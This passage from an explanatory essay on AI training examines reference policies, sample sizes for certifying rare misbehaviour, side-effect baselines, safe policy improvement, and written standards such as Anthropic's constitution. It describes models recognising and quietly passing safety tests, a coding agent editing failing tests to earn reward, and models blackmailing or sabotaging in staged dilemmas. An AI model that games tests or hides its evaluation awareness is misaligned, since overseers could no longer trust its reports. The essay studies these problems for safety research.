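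A base distribution can be good enough and still fail the test. If its true rate is one in ten million, a tenth of the limit, three million samples still have a 26% chance of containing at least one case. Testing many candidates makes the opposite mistake likely, which is to pass a model that isn't good enough. If 20 models all sit exactly at the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The chosen model therefore needs a second test on fresh samples.

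The samples also have to be independent. Three thousand prompts with a thousand runs each make three million samples, but they cover only 3,000 situations. An agent that always misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000 exceeds the limit tenfold, and this test would miss it 97% of the time.

Developers need fewer samples if they know where a fault occurs. If the agent edits tests only when one fails, and failing tests come up in one decision in a thousand, they need to show only that it edits fewer than one failing test in a thousand. That takes 3,000 clean samples. This assumes that the agent never edits tests in other situations, which needs separate evidence.

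If the KL budget is the only protection, no feasible number of samples is enough to test a reference for KL-regularized training. To keep the same behaviour below one in 10,000 responses with a budget of 10 nats, the reference would have to produce it less than about once in 10^43,000 responses. Developers who use a KL penalty therefore also have to examine the reward.

### When test samples differ from deployment

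The calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that this assumption failed when Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it had recognised them as tests.

A model can recognise a test without saying so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a target model's internal activations in words, and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. When they used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A model's written reasoning may also reveal less than it used to. In *Interpretability team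 priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Then only 300,000 of three million clean samples carry information about deployment, which is enough to rule out a rate of one in 100,000 but not one in a million. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer could then show the behaviour once in a thousand decisions, ten times the limit. If the model recognises every test, the samples carry no information about deployment, however many there are.

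Replaying real users' requests makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, but it covers only what people have already asked for. Wherever the samples come from, someone has to define the behaviour before counting it. For the coding agent, that means deciding which changes to a test are acceptable.

### Baselines in penalties for side effects

Alignment researchers who work on side effects have explicitly studied the choice of baseline. A reward usually covers one task and leaves out the rest of the world, so an agent may do damage without losing any reward. Researchers have tried to prevent this by penalizing the agent for changing the world relative to some baseline state. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues show in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) that a poor baseline gives the agent new incentives to behave badly.

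For example, a company's website will go offline at midnight unless an agent renews its security certificate. The agent earns a reward for renewing it. Meanwhile, an employee is adding an article to the site.

| Baseline | What the agent's effects are measured against | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The site as it was when the agent began | Delete the employee's article |
| Inaction from the start | The site as it would now be if the agent had never acted | Renew the certificate, then take the site offline |
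| Stepwise inaction | The site as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these |

With the starting state as the baseline, the new article counts as a change no matter who wrote it, so the agent can lower its penalty by deleting it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Using inaction from the start as the baseline removes this problem, because the employee would have written the article anyway. But the site would also have gone offline, so a working site counts as a side effect. The agent can then collect its reward and undo the result to lower the penalty, which is called offsetting.

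Stepwise inaction avoids both problems. Once the agent has renewed the certificate, doing nothing leaves the site online, so taking it offline would count as a new departure from the baseline.

This baseline has drawbacks too. Each completed action becomes part of the baseline for the next one, much as a reference reset makes the latest policy the new standard. If the agent switches off the site's backups to work faster, it receives a penalty once and then has nothing to gain from switching them on again, even though offsetting would be desirable here. The baseline can also miss delayed harm. An agent that schedules a program to delete files overnight has changed almost nothing by the next step, so the comparison has to project what would happen with and without the action, which requires a simulator.

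Doing nothing may also be dangerous. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. When that crash is the reference, nearly any damage the agent does to the car goes unpenalised. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that following the road would be a better default, but they note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Somebody has to define sensible behaviour separately for each task, such as driving or system administration.

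A baseline also needs a measure of how far the world has moved from it. The simplest measure checks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. It gives the same penalty for deleting one file for good as for deleting a thousand, so after the first loss there is no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability instead averages, over all possible states s, how much harder s has become to reach:

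penalty = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0 ).

Here |S| is the number of states, b is the baseline state, x is the current state, and R(x, s) is how easily the agent can reach s from x, from 0 for impossible to 1. If there are three files that the agent can delete but not restore, there are eight states, all reachable while the files are intact. If we ignore the time it takes to reach a state, deleting one file puts four states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Deleting all three raises the penalty to 0.875.

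With 40 files there are already about a trillion states, and the method Krakovna and colleagues describe compares every pair of states. It also treats all states as equally valuable, so losing a temporary file counts as much as losing a customer database. They suggest giving each state a weight. That would fix the problem, but someone would then have to specify what matters, which the baseline was supposed to make unnecessary. The experiments were preliminary, and the method hasn't become practical for language models. The habit of asking what an agent could gain by exploiting each candidate baseline does carry over.

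### Safe policy improvement

Another field, safe policy improvement, takes the baseline as given and asks how to do better without risking doing worse. It suits settings such as medicine, where an agent cannot experiment freely. The designers have a log of decisions made by an existing policy, the baseline π_b, and train a new policy π from the log alone. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) defines the goal as performing at least as well as the baseline with high probability. With a small tolerance ζ and a permitted failure probability δ, this becomes

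ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

where ρ is a policy's expected total reward in the real environment.

The main danger is an action that appears only a few times in the log and happened to turn out well. A policy that relies on the log alone will choose it far too often. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced a method, SPIBB, that deals with this by counting how often each action appears in each state. If an action appears N times or fewer in a given state, the new policy must give it exactly its baseline probability. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that appear more than N times.

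The threshold N determines the guarantee. According to *More for Less* (2023), the number needed for a tolerance of ζ is

N = ( 32·V² / (ζ²·(1 − γ)²) ) · ln( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ ).

V is the largest possible total reward, γ is the discount applied to each later step, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee improves if the new policy's gain over the baseline, as estimated from the log, is large, because the real gain is then at least that estimate minus ζ.

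The coding agent facing a failing test has one state and four possible responses. If each decision stands alone (γ = 0) and V is 1, N must be about 18,500 for a tolerance of 0.1 with 95% confidence. The table assumes that the log records the proxy reward and that its averages are accurate.

| Failing tests in the log | Edited tests in the log | New policy | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
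| 10,000 | 1,000 | Same as the baseline: 60% fixes, 30% reports of failure, 10% edits | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 90% fixes, 10% edits | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 100% edits | 1.00 | 0 |

The guarantee holds in every row. In the last row, the guaranteed minimum gain in proxy reward is 0.26 and the policy gains 0.36, but the user loses everything. With 100,000 records, edited tests stayed at 10% only because the log contained too few of them, and more data removed that accidental protection. The agent never asks the user what the test should check, because the baseline never did and so the log has no examples of it.

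If the log recorded true value instead, the last policy would always fix the bug. But a correct reward doesn't improve the baseline. With only 10,000 records, the new policy would still copy the baseline exactly and edit one test in ten, which would satisfy "no worse than the baseline".

SPIBB falls back on the baseline in states where data are scarce, whereas the pessimistic imitator described earlier defers to a person. Falling back makes sense if the baseline is an experienced operator whose judgement extends to unusual cases, but less so if it is a learned model, because there are few records of how the model behaves in those states.

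The required counts also rise steeply. With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of up to one point a step and a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum total reward, the formula requires about 25 million examples of each action in each state. Researchers therefore usually tune N by experiment, so the tolerance is no longer proven. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* reports that SPIBB still does well in tests, and softens its strict threshold so that the policy can make small changes where data are scarce. An agent that works with text almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so counting would require grouping similar states.

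### Written standards

Neither field can establish that its baseline is acceptable. Developers need a written standard for that, and in 2026 two large companies published one for their models.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. The document is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in supervised learning and reinforcement learning (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, in *Scaling Laws*). According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

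Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is still a draft, and went out for public consultation in September 2026. The 37-page document should guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. A model must also fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

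Under that last rule, the coding agent should report failure if it can't fix the bug, even though editing the test would earn more reward. People outside the company can object to the rule before any model trains on it.

Even with a rule, someone must still judge whether a particular edit works around the test or repairs a faulty one. Anthropic's preference for reasons over rules should help in situations that nobody foresaw, but it makes violations harder to count. Reviewers can more easily agree on whether an agent changed a test without permission than on whether it acted with integrity.

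A written standard also doesn't produce actions, so developers have to turn it into training examples and rewards, normally using an existing model.

### How far training towards a standard generalizes

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of teaching older Claude models to behave as the constitution intends. The main tests were fictional dilemmas in which the model, acting on its own, could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

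Training on about 10,000 examples of the assistant resisting temptation in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data brought it to about 1%. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so it made the test less informative without making the model much safer elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been through this kind of training, which is a second reason to discount its perfect score.

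In another set of conversations, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations produced the same improvement as training on about 85 million tokens of imitated tests, and the model trained on them did best overall on a broader audit. Because the conversations looked so unlike the tests, this result is better evidence that the model learned something general.

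In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large, well-made set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but this was an easy test because the training environments were aimed at harmlessness.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a much less encouraging result, using the documents that Tice and colleagues wrote about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. The effects of the bad documents tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. On realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on the good documents scored about the same as one trained on the bad ones. The two results may be compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues used documents about one particular character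 and its reasons, and tested mainly on staged dilemmas. Still, realistic tasks are closer to what developers care about, so the negative result deserves considerable weight.

Anthropic's most recent assessment is also cautious. Lindsey writes in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This summarizes a research team's experience rather than a controlled experiment, but it comes seven months after the encouraging results, from the company that has put the most work into a written constitution.

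### What is left to the reference

Kutasov and colleagues think that when training towards a standard doesn't generalize to a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, and the failures appeared when models used tools. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training were tied to the name. This evidence is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

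If they are right, the starting model determines whatever the standard doesn't cover, just as a reference policy determines whatever the reward leaves open. That would be a reason for developers to apply the standard before they freeze a reference as well as after. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents discussing a written specification before the usual fine-tuning, and found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values because their earlier documents differed.

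It also matters which model writes the training examples. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, in a version of Google's Gemini whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. Having a different model write the responses to certain small sets of prompts removed these two traits, but deleting those prompts did not. Developers who fine-tune a reference on another model's responses may therefore pass on that model's faults even if they filter the responses.

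The same dependence affects written standards. In the advice experiment, the constitution supplied the standard, but an existing model's reading of it determined what the new model learned. Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4 because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they were trying to remove. They also tried selecting examples with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF. This did worse than a simple filter, probably because the preference model was poor at judging proper conduct in such situations.

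For the coding agent, developers could write the rule that it must not change an existing test without the user's consent, train the model on the reasons for the rule, and only then freeze the model as the reference. They could then try the reference on failing tests unlike those in the training data. If it never broke the rule in 3,000 independent runs and had not recognised that it was being evaluated, its violation rate would very probably be below one in a thousand.

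That would be a much better reference than the original, but if β is small, a reward that favours edited tests could still make them far more common. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it. The developers would have to write the rule into the reward too, and repeat the 3,000 runs on the trained agent.
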